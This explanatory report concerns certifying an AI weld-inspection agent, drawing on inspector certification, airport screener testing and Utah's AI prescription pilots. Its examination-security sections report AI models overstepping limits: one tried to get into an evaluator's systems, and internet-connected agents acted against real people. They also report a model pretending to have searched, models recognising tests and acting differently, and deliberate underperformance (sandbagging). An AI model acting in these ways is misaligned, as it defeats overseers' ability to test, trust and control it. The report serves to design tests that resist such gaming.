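Machines are easier to examine than people in other ways. A hash identifies a version far more reliably than a photograph identifies a person. An examiner can also repeat a question under different conditions, because the agent will not remember it. For example, an agent might refer a doubtful weld when the file's label suggests an examination, but accept the same weld when the label suggests a routine job. If the difference persists over many runs, the label probably caused it.

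## Making the examination hard to game

An examiner must control who sees the recordings and master reports, and be sure which agent is sitting the examination. This control, called custody, comes before every other defence because fresh recordings and strict marking are useless once the answers have leaked.

### Custody of the recordings and the agent

BINDT is ultimately responsible for the security of all specimens, master reports and question banks, and audits the centres that hold them. A centre may be on an employer's premises, but only with extra controls on confidentiality. A representative of the certification or qualifying body must also be present and in charge there.

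The developer can hand over the frozen version of an agent for the certifier to run on the examination recordings, using the certifier's own computer with no outside connection. The developer then receives only the result. A rented model runs on its supplier's machines, so the certifier has to send the recordings there and cannot check the supplier's promise to delete them. The safest course is to treat any recording that has left the certifier's machines as published and never use it again.

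The examination computer also has to prevent the candidate from acting outside the examination. In one security test that AISI had accidentally made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing systems, which set off an alert. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a worse incident, reported that August, in which agents with internet access went outside their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest security tests. Before resuming most of its testing, it restricted internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered their design. A weld-reading agent doesn't need the internet to sit an examination, so the certifier can withhold it.

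To prove that the plant uses the version that passed, the certifier can record a hash of every file, and the plant's software can check the files against those hashes before each batch of welds. Even if the files match, the agent can behave differently in the plant than it did in the examination. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast how often OpenAI's models would misbehave after release. They predicted that 1.7 times in 100,000 conversations, GPT-5.4 would use a web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched. The actual rate was 35.2 times in 100,000. The researchers blamed most of their largest errors on differences between the testing software and the live service.

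The hash should therefore cover the file converter and the other software around the model. After installation, the certifier should also send a few dozen recordings through the plant's system and compare the answers with those from the examination computer.

### Fresh recordings

The recordings become harder to keep secret as more people handle them, so part of every examination should be new. New flaws in new pipe are the most secure and the most expensive option. Virtual flaws cost less, but if an old crack is only moved to another place in an old recording, an agent that has memorised the recording could still recognise the weld or the crack. A good variant combines a crack and a weld that no earlier candidate has seen.

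Keeping some old recordings in the examination lets the examiner check for contamination. Suppose an agent finds 98% of 150 flaws from earlier examinations and 90% of 150 new ones. The standard error of the difference is √[(0.98 × 0.02 + 0.90 × 0.10)/150], or 2.7 percentage points. The 8-point gap is about three times that, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. With only 30 flaws in each set, the standard error would be about 6 points, and the same gap would be weak evidence of contamination.

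The new flaws might also simply be harder. To find out, the examiner can ask inspectors who have seen neither set to read both. If they do equally well on both sets, the agent has probably seen the old recordings. This comparison fails if the new recordings have leaked too, or if the developer trained the agent on close imitations of both sets.

### Counting every attempt

A developer could get around a limit on attempts by changing one sentence of the agent's instructions and entering the agent as a new product, or by going to another certifier. Certifiers therefore need a shared register of every attempt, including abandoned ones, with the hash of each version. Versions that use the same model should count as one agent unless the developer can show that a change affects how the agent reads welds. BINDT counts only a candidate's most recent result, which stops people from choosing their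 best score. The same rule would suit software.

The certifier should also limit feedback, because a developer who learned the result for each recording could reconstruct much of the master report after a few attempts. BINDT tells candidates their score on each part of the examination and briefly explains any failure. The certifier should give only totals for each group of recordings and use different recordings in a retake.

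Before the examination, the developer should also have to state the detection rate it expects. Williams and colleagues committed to predictions for GPT-5.4 before they looked at the results. If a developer predicts 92% from its own data and the agent scores 99.8%, the certifier has reason to look for a leak. A dishonest developer could predict a higher figure, but would have to produce data to support it.

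The certifier also has to check the record of each attempt for cheating. AISI tested its automatic monitor on examples of cheating that people had already identified, to estimate how many cases it would miss. A certifier can test its own monitor the same way with a few staged violations.

### How airports test their screeners

All these measures protect an announced examination, but an agent may be more careful in an examination than at work. Airports have long used unannounced tests to check the people who search X-ray images of baggage. In threat image projection, software inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was fictional. If it was, the screener has to examine the bag again without the added image; otherwise, staff search the bag.

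Airports add these images to 1% to 4% of bags. Screeners know that the system is monitoring them, but not which bags will contain the images. In the European Union, screeners who score below a threshold must take extra training. People are more likely to miss things they rarely see, so the images also keep screeners alert.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues) analysed about 1.2 million tests in which software added a fictional threat to the X-ray image of a bag. The tests were taken by 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. The paper compared their scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners caught 79% of the covert items. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on the fictional threats had nearly 50% higher odds of passing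 a covert test.

This is good evidence that inserted cases measure a real skill. Earlier work was less clear, because one team found a moderate correlation in one set of data and none in another. But scores were higher on fictional threats than on covert tests, so a screener who finds 90% of the fictional threats will probably find a smaller share of real ones.

Scores on the fictional threats also became less informative. In the first half-year, a reliability of 0.7 required about 93 images per screener, which means that 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between screeners and the rest from chance. By the eighth half-year, the same reliability required 189 images because average scores had risen and most screeners were near the top. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images each year, but the researchers could not tell whether screeners had improved or had become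 familiar with the images.

Some of the inserted images also look artificial. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) showed 600 inserted images to 83 screeners. In almost one image in six, the threat lay at an odd angle to the objects around it, which made it easier to find. The researchers estimated that without this fault, the airport's screeners would have missed 12.8% of the threats instead of 11.7%. The choice of bag had a much larger effect, as the detection rate fell by about 10 percentage points when the researchers left out simple bags. A certifier who adds flaws only to clean, simple welds would overrate an agent in the same way.

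### Seeding flaws into an agent's work

A certifier could test the weld-reading agent by placing recordings with known flaws among its ordinary work. Adding a fake flaw to the recording of a real weld, as airports add fake threats to X-ray images of real bags, is risky. If the system failed to remove the agent's report of the fake flaw, the plant might cut out a sound weld. If the agent never read the original recording, nobody would have inspected the real weld.

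It is safer to seed a complete recording of a weld that does not exist at the plant. Some airports similarly test checked-baggage screeners with a prepared image of a whole bag containing a threat. This works only where screeners cannot see the bag itself, a condition that an agent reading files also meets because it never sees the pipe. The certifier can also check the quality of prepared recordings beforehand and include sound welds, so that the test measures false calls as well as missed flaws.

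The certifier would run a small program, a gateway, between the plant's records and the agent. It would work as follows:

1. The gateway gives the seeded recording a plausible weld number, date, drawing and set of earlier scans, then adds it to the queue.
2. The agent reads it and sends its decision to the gateway, as it does for every weld.
3. The gateway checks a secret list. It passes decisions about real welds to the plant and keeps decisions about seeded ones for the certifier.
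4. The gateway deletes the seeded files, so that nobody later compares a real weld with an invented one.

The agent must have no other way to order work or contact staff, since a message such as "stop the line, weld 418 is cracked" could cause real action before the gateway intervened. If the gateway breaks down, it should release no decisions. One senior person at the plant should be able to open the list in an emergency. Even if all this failed, a technician would waste an hour looking for a weld that isn't there, and the pipe would not be damaged.

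When the agent refers a seeded weld to an inspector, the gateway can intercept the referral, or it can let the inspector decide and then reveal that the weld was invented. The second option also tests the inspector, though it takes up working time. If the agent accepts a seeded weld with a serious flaw, an inspector should re-read the real welds of that type that the agent has recently accepted.

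Suppose plants give the agent 100,000 welds a year and the certifier adds 1,000, of which 600 each contain a different flaw over the acceptance limit. If the agent accepts none of the 600, the certifier can say with 95% confidence that it accepts fewer than 0.5% of such welds. The added welds would raise the share of flawed welds in the queue only from 0.5% to about 1.1%, whereas more than half of the welds in the examination are flawed. The certifier can pool results from many plants because the agent is the same everywhere, but it should also check each plant separately, since one may be sending the agent poor data.

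### Whether the agent can recognise a seeded case

Keeping a test secret does not necessarily hide the fact that it is a test. Williams and colleagues asked a separate copy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to sort records of the model's work into tests and real use. It classified as tests 98.9% to 100% of the records from each group of conventional tests, public or private, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. It relied largely on obvious signs, such as questions written like an examination.

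The researchers had much more success when they took real conversations and let the model write the next reply. Three measures of test recognition then stayed within 2.6 times their level in real use. They also tried this with coding agents, using another model to imitate their tools' responses. When that model had material such as the original record and the matching version of the code, a detector mistook the simulated work for real work 49.5% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. Without that material, the figure was 11.6%. These were conversations and programming tasks, but the result favours seeding recordings from real plants, with real paperwork.

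Invented scenarios are harder to disguise. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, used one model to criticise each step of a simulated safety test and another to rewrite it more realistically. They then showed the tested model pairs of records, one from a test and one from real use. With the rewrites, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the test more realistic in 26% of pairs, up from 10%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figure rose only from 2% to 7%. Giving the models the software that programmers ordinarily use also helped in coding tests, but most of the gap remained.

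More realism also changed the results. Sonnet 4.6 went along with harmful requests more often when they were hidden in routine work than in the cruder tests, where the harm was obvious and it refused. GPT-5.5, by contrast, behaved better in the realistic tests. A certifier testing resistance to pressure should therefore use a note that a manager is more likely to write, saying that the plant restarts at six and that this ridge has always looked odd, rather than one that says "accept this cracked weld".

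The problem is likely to grow. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 models could tell 413 records of tests from 333 records of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among models from the same company, the newest scored highest. All 12 models are older than today's leading ones.

An examiner cannot rely on a model to mention that it has recognised a test. AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests in 45.5% of cases when asked afterwards, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, but mentioned a test unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0%. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, which reports these figures, also describes an attempt to detect this recognition from a model's internal activity. The study used a model trained to put a section sign (§) in its answer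 when it recognises a test. The researchers tried three families of detection methods, and none could reliably predict when the sign would appear.

A certifier needs to know whether recognising the examination changes the agent's decisions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research showing that a model's ability to recognise a test and its tendency to act on that recognition vary independently. The certifier can measure this effect by giving the agent matched recordings in the examination and in seeded work. If the agent refers 95% of ambiguous welds in the examination but only 80% at the plant, the examination has overstated its caution.

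Poor data at the plant could cause the same drop. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* describes running tasks from real work in the testing environment to distinguish the effect of the task from that of its surroundings. A certifier could separate the two causes in the same way, by running ordinary plant recordings on the examination computer. If the agent is more cautious there than at the plant, with the same files and software, something about the examination is affecting it.

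### Detecting deliberate underperformance

When a score will serve as the baseline for later versions, the certifier must also consider whether the agent held back. In AISI's auditing game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), auditors spent 160 hours of staff time on five models. They studied the models' answers, tried different instructions and took readings of the models' internal activity. They classified only one model correctly and wrongly accused all three honest models of holding back.

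They were then given another 80 hours, in which they could also train the models, and got two of the five right. Training on a single correct example restored full performance in every model that had been holding back. It also improved some of the honest models, so improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding its ability. The researchers had trained the underperforming models to hold back, and models that learned to do so in some other way might be harder to restore.

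To check a baseline score, the certifier can train a spare copy of the agent on a few correctly read welds and test it again. If the score jumps, the original baseline was too low, whether or not the agent underperformed on purpose. The developer has to provide enough access to train the copy, and the certificate still applies only to the version without this extra training.

### Who examines the agent, and who pays

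BINDT requires examiners to get special approval before they examine someone who works at the same site, and it has a two-year ban on examining one's own trainees. A trainer wants pupils to pass and may have taught them what the examiner looks for. For an agent, the ban should cover anyone who prepared its training data, wrote its instructions or advised its developer on the examination. It should also cover companies. Trueflaw, for example, should not supply the specimens for an examination of its own software.

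A strict ban would leave few experts. Staff of AISI and of the AI company Anthropic worked together on both the auditing game and the research on realistic tests. AISI, a government body, knows how to test advanced AI, and BINDT knows how to certify weld inspectors, but neither has the other's experience. On a joint panel, AI specialists could protect the test from gaming while Level 3 inspectors decide what counts as a correct answer.

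Outside examiners often lack data as well. Williams and colleagues got their best forecasts from OpenAI's private records. Forecasts from a public collection of conversations were wrong by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for the private data. In weld inspection, plants and inspection companies hold the recordings, not the AI developer, so a scheme could require every plant that uses a certified agent to give the certifier a sample.

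It is harder to keep fees from influencing the certifier. In the PCN scheme, the candidate or a sponsor, often the employer, pays the fees, but no single candidate matters much to BINDT's income. A certifier of weld-reading agents might have only five customers, each providing a fifth of its revenue and free to go to a more lenient rival. The certifier should collect the full fee before the examination and keep it whatever the result. It would be better still for a public body to assign the certifier instead of letting the developer choose.

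Plants could pay instead, through a small levy on each weld an agent reads. If an examination cost £1 million and the agent read 100,000 welds a year for two years, £5 a weld would cover it. But a certifier that received the levy only for agents it had passed would have a reason to pass them, so the money should go into a common fund that also pays for examinations that agents fail.

The certifier must also be financially independent enough to give no result. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own tests unreliable. A certifier that depends on the developer's next fee would find that decision much harder.

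## Replacing supervised hours with supervised cases

An agent that has passed a secure examination has never made a decision at a working plant. Human candidates get that experience during their 180 days of supervised work. A certifier has to know what those days are for before choosing a substitute.

### What supervision does for a trainee

Supervised work builds skill. When a trainee mistakes a ridge for a crack, the supervisor explains the difference, and the trainee is less likely to repeat the mistake. The work also exposes the trainee to welds that no training course includes, such as one with a badly ground surface or an unrecorded repair. And it lets an experienced colleague judge the trainee's character, for example by seeing whether they ask for help or sign for a scan they did not finish.

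A frozen agent does not learn from supervised work. Its developer may learn from its mistakes, but a repaired agent is a new version. Supervision can therefore only provide evidence of how well the agent works, and the number of days is a poor measure of that evidence. A hundred days of inspecting sound welds in one size of pipe would reveal less about the agent than a week of inspecting varied welds.

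The certifier should count supervised cases, meaning real cases that the agent decides and a qualified person also checks. It should set a minimum for each kind of weld in the agent's scope, so that the agent cannot meet the requirement with easy welds alone.

Elapsed time still has some value because conditions vary, even though the agent does not improve. An afternoon's recordings may all come from one technician with one new probe. Over several months, probes wear, contractors change and tired crews rush to finish before a restart. The cases should therefore span several months and several plants.

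The agent's referral rate is a rough equivalent of the supervisor's impression of a trainee's character. An agent that can tell when people are reviewing its work might be more careful then, so the certifier should compare the rate before and after each reduction in supervision.

### Four stages

Supervision can start with silent running, in which inspectors read every weld as usual and the agent reads the same recordings. Software stores the agent's answers where the inspectors cannot see them. The agent can do no harm at this stage, and the inspectors' answers are independent of the agent's. Silent running is also cheap, because the plant would have paid for the human readings anyway.

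Silent running also gives a rough estimate of how many flaws both the agent and the inspectors missed. Suppose the agent reports 40 real flaws, the inspectors report 36, and 32 appear on both lists. The inspectors found 32 of the agent's 40, or 80%. If they found 80% of all flaws, there are 36/0.8 = 45 in total. The two lists together contain 44, so about one flaw remains undiscovered. This method assumes that the agent and the inspectors miss flaws independently. If both tend to miss the same hard-to-detect cracks, the true number is higher.

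In the next stage, the agent proposes a decision and nothing happens until a person approves it. This tests parts of the system that silent running does not exercise, such as the notes the agent attaches to its referrals. In the stage after that, the agent's decisions take effect at once and a person reviews every one soon afterwards. By then, a patient may already have taken the prescribed pills. A plant can review an accepted weld before putting the pipe back under pressure, so this stage is safer for welds than for medicines.

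Finally, people review only a random sample. A 10% sample will miss nine mistakes out of ten, so it can measure an error rate but offers little protection against any single error.

The certifier should decide whether an agent moves up a stage, using pass marks and case numbers fixed in advance. If the developer can keep adding cases until the agreement rate rises above the pass mark, a weak agent will eventually get through. Demotion should be automatic, without waiting for statistical proof, because a wrong demotion only takes up some inspector time.

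### Utah's prescription pilots

The fullest public example of staged supervision comes from medicine. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, created in 2024, can temporarily waive state rules to let a company test an AI system under supervision. In October 2025 it signed an agreement with Doctronic, whose agent renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal laws do not technically allow this, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

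A patient proves their identity and photographs the label of a medicine they already take. The agent checks a national record of dispensed prescriptions, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illnesses. It can either renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or refer the patient to a physician. It is not allowed to start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

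The agreement omits silent running and starts with human approval. Published accounts disagree about how long that stage lasts. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in a medical journal, gives 250 patients, whereas Medical Economics (2026) reports 250 decisions in each class of drug. The signed text, published as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), sets a single total of 250 patients for all drugs. The state has since changed the rule. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now moves up separately, once it reaches 250 prescriptions and the office approves.

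The change is an improvement because, under the original rule, 250 patients would have provided little more than one case per drug on average, and common blood pressure tablets might have made up most of the cases. With nine groups, for example, the new rule would require 2,250 cases. But rare drugs within a large group could still go almost unchecked.

After the approval stage, the original agreement requires physicians to retrospectively review every decision for the next 1,000 patients, and then 5% to 10% of renewals each month. It lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often physicians agree with the agent, but sets no pass marks. It also doesn't specify any event that would return the agent to the previous stage, although the state can end the pilot at any time.

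Later agreements are stricter. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's comparison of its first two pilots gives the terms for Legion Health, whose agent renews psychiatric medicines. Physicians must agree with more than 98% of the agent's first 250 decisions, which allows four disagreements, and with more than 99% of the next 1,000, which allows nine.

### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months of the Doctronic pilot, when physicians were still approving every renewal. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The agent referred the remaining 28% of cases to physicians, who considered 31% of these referrals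 overcautious.

The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. In 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one physician approved. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* adds that the sample was small and that the state had begun an independent review.

The 97% figure is weaker evidence than the 91%, because second physicians read only the cases that the first ones had questioned, so their review could only raise the approval rate. If they had also read the approved cases and independently questioned 9% of them, both physicians would have approved only 83% of the renewals.

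The state also told its medical board, in slides titled State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, that reviewers agreed with the agent as often as they agreed with each other. This is reassuring about the agent but suggests that agreement is a poor pass mark. If two good physicians agree about 90% of the time, a good physician would fail Legion's 98% standard, and an agent could pass only on easier cases or with more lenient reviewers. The certifier should have an independent expert settle each disagreement, then count the agent's errors.

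The physicians judged whether a renewal was appropriate from the information that the agent had gathered. They sometimes asked for more, but if the agent had failed to ask about a new symptom, its file would still look complete. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledges that the dispensing record lacks test results, blood pressure readings and new diagnoses, and that this information is most useful in treating chronic disease, which is the pilot's purpose. It argues that many human prescribers also renew medicines without a full record. That is a fair defence of the service, but it does not make the review a better test of the agent. For the same reason, a supervisor of the weld-reading agent should open the original recording instead of reading the agent's summary.

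The 91% match in supervised cases was lower than earlier results. Before the pilot, Doctronic reported a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which its treatment plans matched those of clinicians 99.2% of the time. Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) reports that the Utah Department of Commerce had also cited a match of more than 99%. Urgent care and renewals are different tasks, so the drop does not show that the agent got worse, but a regulator who relied on the earlier figure would have expected far fewer disagreements.

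Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals after seeing which referrals were overcautious. Tuning is sensible, but it produces a different agent. If a developer tunes its agent after case 200 of 250, only the last 50 cases test the new version. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello of Stanford fears vendors may make large changes with less scrutiny once people have accepted a system.

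### The medical board's objections

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They complained that they had learned of it only after it went live. They also argued that every renewal "requires reassessment and clinical decision-making", because a patient might otherwise stay on an unsuitable medicine for months or years (Fierce Healthcare, *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing*). The consumer group Public Citizen made a similar objection in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026).

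The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was still approving every renewal, that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the state could cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. They offered to give the board data on disagreements and referrals, and the two sides later set up a joint working group.

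The reply gave a good reason not to suspend the approval stage, when a physician could stop any bad renewal, but it did not answer the board's objection to the later stages, in which the agent would act first. Doctronic's founders argue that the comparison should be with patients who go without medicine because they cannot get a timely renewal. They are right that delay also causes harm, but the state had little evidence that the pilot reduced that harm. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefits. The state planned to measure most of the benefits in later stages.

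Outside criticism also changed the list of drugs. Members of Utah's medical and pharmacy boards had raised concerns about drugs that affect heart rhythm, and the state removed one, flecainide. It also proposed extra questions and physician visits for patients on blood thinners. These changes came from people who knew which drugs were dangerous, whereas 250 cases might have included no patient on flecainide.

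### From renewals to first prescriptions

In October 2026 Utah extended its programme to first prescriptions. Nolla Health announced that its agent could diagnose mild and moderate acne in adults and prescribe creams and gels from a short approved list. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) lists three stages: 100 patients with approval beforehand, 500 with daily review afterwards, and then review of a weekly sample.

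| Stage | Doctronic, renewals | Legion, psychiatric renewals | Nolla, first acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval first | 250 patients, later changed to 250 prescriptions per group of medicines | 250 requests | 100 patients |
| Review of every case afterwards | 1,000 patients | 1,000 requests | 500 patients |
| Sampling | 5% to 10% a month | A random sample each month | A sample each week |

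The state's description of Nolla's type of pilot differs in some details. In the first stage, two independent physicians must approve each prescription. To move up, an agent needs at least 95% agreement and must never have missed a "hard stop", a condition such as pregnancy that means it must hand the case to a person. Sampling then covers at least 10% of cases each month.

In these pilots, the company must also report a severe harm, a data breach or a critical failure within 24 hours, and the agent immediately goes back to having every decision approved. This demotion rule is better designed than the original Doctronic agreement because nobody has to negotiate while patients are at risk.

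Two other pilots, for prescription renewals and pelvic floor therapy, had not begun by early October. Vaidya (2026) notes in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* that the three newly approved systems could ultimately provide care plans and medicines without human review. The state has also brought in outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). State-approved evaluators will examine new proposals, while auditing firms and academic health organisations check decision records from pilots like Nolla's and try to break the agents' safeguards. This partly answers the criticism that companies were evaluating their own systems.

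Federal law remains a problem. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive only its own rules, and asked whether Nolla's agent is a medical device that needs FDA permission.

### What 250 cases prove

If physicians check 250 of an agent's decisions and find no errors, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, it would make about 1,200 errors in 100,000 renewals. Checking another 1,000 decisions without finding an error would lower the upper limit to about 0.24%.

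Detecting rare harms takes far more cases. If one decision in 5,000 causes serious harm, the first 250 cases have only a 5% chance of including such a decision, and the first 1,250 have a 22% chance. Sampling afterwards will miss most of the rest. If the agent makes 10,000 decisions a month and two are seriously harmful, a 10% sample has only a 19% chance of including either one, so the scheme also needs reports from patients and pharmacists.

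Rare types of case are just as easy to overlook. If one patient in 100 takes a particular combination of drugs, 250 cases will include two or three such patients on average, with an 8% chance of including none. Even if the agent decided three such cases correctly, its error rate on them could still be over 60%. The certifier should either deliberately collect enough of these cases or keep requiring human approval for them after common cases no longer need it.

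### When the supervisor accepts a wrong answer

All these figures assume that supervisors notice every error. If they notice only half, 250 cases without a reported error are consistent with a true error rate as high as 2.4%. If they notice one in five, the limit rises to about 6%.

Experiments suggest that such lapses are common. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen, Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. In the main test, 12 of the 40 suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of the X-rays correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%, so even they gave the wrong grade more often than not after a wrong suggestion.

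Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt found a smaller effect on prescribing in *Automation bias* (2014). They gave 26 British general practitioners 20 invented cases and asked for a prescription before and after computer advice, which was wrong in six of the cases. The doctors changed a correct prescription to a wrong one in 5.2% of all cases, or about one in six of those with bad advice. Overall, correct prescriptions still rose from 50% to 58%. These doctors had committed to an answer before they saw the advice, which may be why fewer were misled, though the tasks were too different for a firm comparison.

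A model's explanations seem to offer little protection against its bad advice. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey, Shepard and colleagues tested 457 hospital clinicians, who diagnosed 73% of cases correctly without help. Advice from a deliberately biased model reduced their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the model showed which parts of the X-ray its advice was based on, their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points.

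People in these experiments were not treating real patients and might have been more careful at work. But the advice in the first two trials was wrong about a third of the time, so participants had more reason to expect an error than a supervisor who has approved 500 correct answers in a row.

A supervised case is hardly evidence of the agent's competence if the supervisor mostly follows the agent. The best remedy is to make supervisors record their own decision before the software shows them the agent's. This takes as long as a full inspection, so it removes most of the time saving during the supervised period.

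The certifier can also test the supervisors. In the approval stage, it can change the agent's answer to "accept" for some of the seeded recordings of cracked welds. An inspector who approves 12 out of 60 such answers misses about 20% of wrong acceptances, and the certifier should discount the cases that inspector has supervised.

### A supervised period for the weld-reading agent

Real welds alone cannot provide enough evidence about missed cracks. If one weld in 200 has a flaw that calls for rejection, 10,000 welds will include only about 50 flawed ones. Even if the agent accepts none of the 50, its true rate of accepting flawed welds could still be almost 6%. Showing that the rate is no higher than 1% would take about 60,000 welds.

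X-raying a sample of the welds that both the agent and the inspector accepted would not help much either. If 200 X-rays revealed no flaws, up to 1.5% of the accepted welds could still be flawed, three times the share the plant started with. Seeded recordings therefore have to provide most of the evidence about missed flaws. The real welds provide evidence about false calls, referrals and the quality of the plant's data.

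The numbers below are illustrative. Each seeded recording contains a different flaw, with equal numbers of the three flaw types in the agent's scope.

| Stage | Who decides | Real welds | Seeded flawed welds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | An inspector, who never sees the agent's answer | 3,000 | 150 |
| Approval first | An inspector, who records a decision before seeing the agent's | 2,000 | 51, plus 60 with a false "accept" |
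| Review afterwards | The agent, with an inspector reading every weld before the pipe returns to service | 5,000 | 99 |
| Sampling | The agent, with an inspector reading a random 10% of accepted welds | Continuing | Continuing |

The agent's own answers cover 300 seeded flaws. If it accepts none of them, the certifier can be 95% confident that it accepts fewer than 1% of welds with such flaws, or fewer than 3% for any one flaw type. Unlike the agent, the inspectors will probably notice that flaws have become more common, so their results may look a little too good.

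The welds should come from at least five plants over at least six months, with a minimum of 300 from each plant and from each band of wall thickness. At 20 minutes per weld, reading all 10,000 takes about 3,300 hours, or roughly two years' work for one inspector. The plants would need most of those hours even without an agent.

A Level 3 inspector who works for neither the developer nor the plant should settle each disagreement without knowing which answer came from the agent. The certifier then decides whether the agent moves up. If the developer changes the agent during the supervised period, the count of supervised cases starts again.

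Some events should move the agent down at once:

- **It accepts a weld with a flaw over the limit, real or seeded.** Every plant goes back to human approval for that type of weld, because every copy has the same weakness.
- **Its referral rate moves sharply.** If it referred 8% of welds in silent running, chance alone would rarely take a month's rate for 1,000 similar welds outside the range from 5.4% to 10.6%.
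- **One plant's recordings fail the input checks unusually often.** Only that plant goes back to approval, since the fault is probably in its equipment or data.
- **Inspectors approve too many of the false acceptances.** The agent stays where it is, or goes back to silent running, until the plant has supervisors whose checks mean something.

A plant that installs the agent later does not need to repeat the whole programme, because the version is the same. Inspectors should still approve the agent's first 300 decisions there, because the plant's probes, file converter and records are new to the agent. If none of the 300 recordings has a serious data fault, such faults probably affect fewer than 1% of the plant's welds.

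## Renewing, re-testing and withdrawing a certificate

An examination and a supervised period show what a candidate could do at the time. Certifiers have to decide how long to rely on that evidence and what should make them stop.

### How inspectors keep a certificate

A PCN certificate lasts five years. A Level 2 inspector can renew it the first time without an examination by earning 100 points under BINDT's credit system. A day of inspection work earns two points, up to 25 a year and 95 over the five years. Training, teaching, research and membership of a professional society also earn points. An inspector who works 48 days in five years and belongs to a society throughout will have enough. The points are evidence that the inspector has kept working, but they don't measure whether the work was correct.

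After ten years, the inspector has to retake the practical examination and write an instruction. Canada has recently adopted a similar arrangement. For renewals due from 15 April 2026, Natural Resources Canada's *Renewing Your NDT Certification* requires either credits or a practical examination. For a Level 2 inspector, that examination consists of one specimen and a written instruction. A credit application that falls short counts as a failed attempt.

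These rules guard against several kinds of decline. The annual near-vision test catches failing eyesight, which people may not notice in themselves. BINDT can suspend or withdraw a certificate for lack of practice, after a continuous break of more than a year or shorter breaks totalling more than two years. Holidays and illnesses of less than 30 days don't count. The practical examination can reveal fading skill or bad habits, and the expiry date gives the certifier a chance to catch problems that nobody has reported. Certificate holders must also keep a register of complaints about their work, and they can lose the certificate if a complaint is upheld.

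An inspector who fails a renewal examination in Britain loses the certificate immediately, though BINDT still allows the usual two retests, within six months. Natural Resources Canada invalidates the certificate only if the inspector also fails the retests. Many US inspectors who failed a requalification test later passed a retest, so the British rule probably stops some competent inspectors from working, while the Canadian rule may let some weak inspectors work for longer.

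### Why the calendar suits software badly

If nothing around it changes, an agent that is never modified should read a recording as well in five years as it does today. But its developer could replace the model the day after the examination, and a five-year certificate that expired only by date would cover the replacement for the rest of its term.

An agent's results can also get worse while the agent stays the same, because its inputs drift. A probe wears out, a new contractor scans too fast, or the plant buys pipe whose steel scatters more sound. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift* (2026), a review of medical AI, likewise notes that health data are likely to change over time and that this can affect a device's performance. Pipes also age, so they may develop a kind of crack that the plant did not have when the agent was certified.

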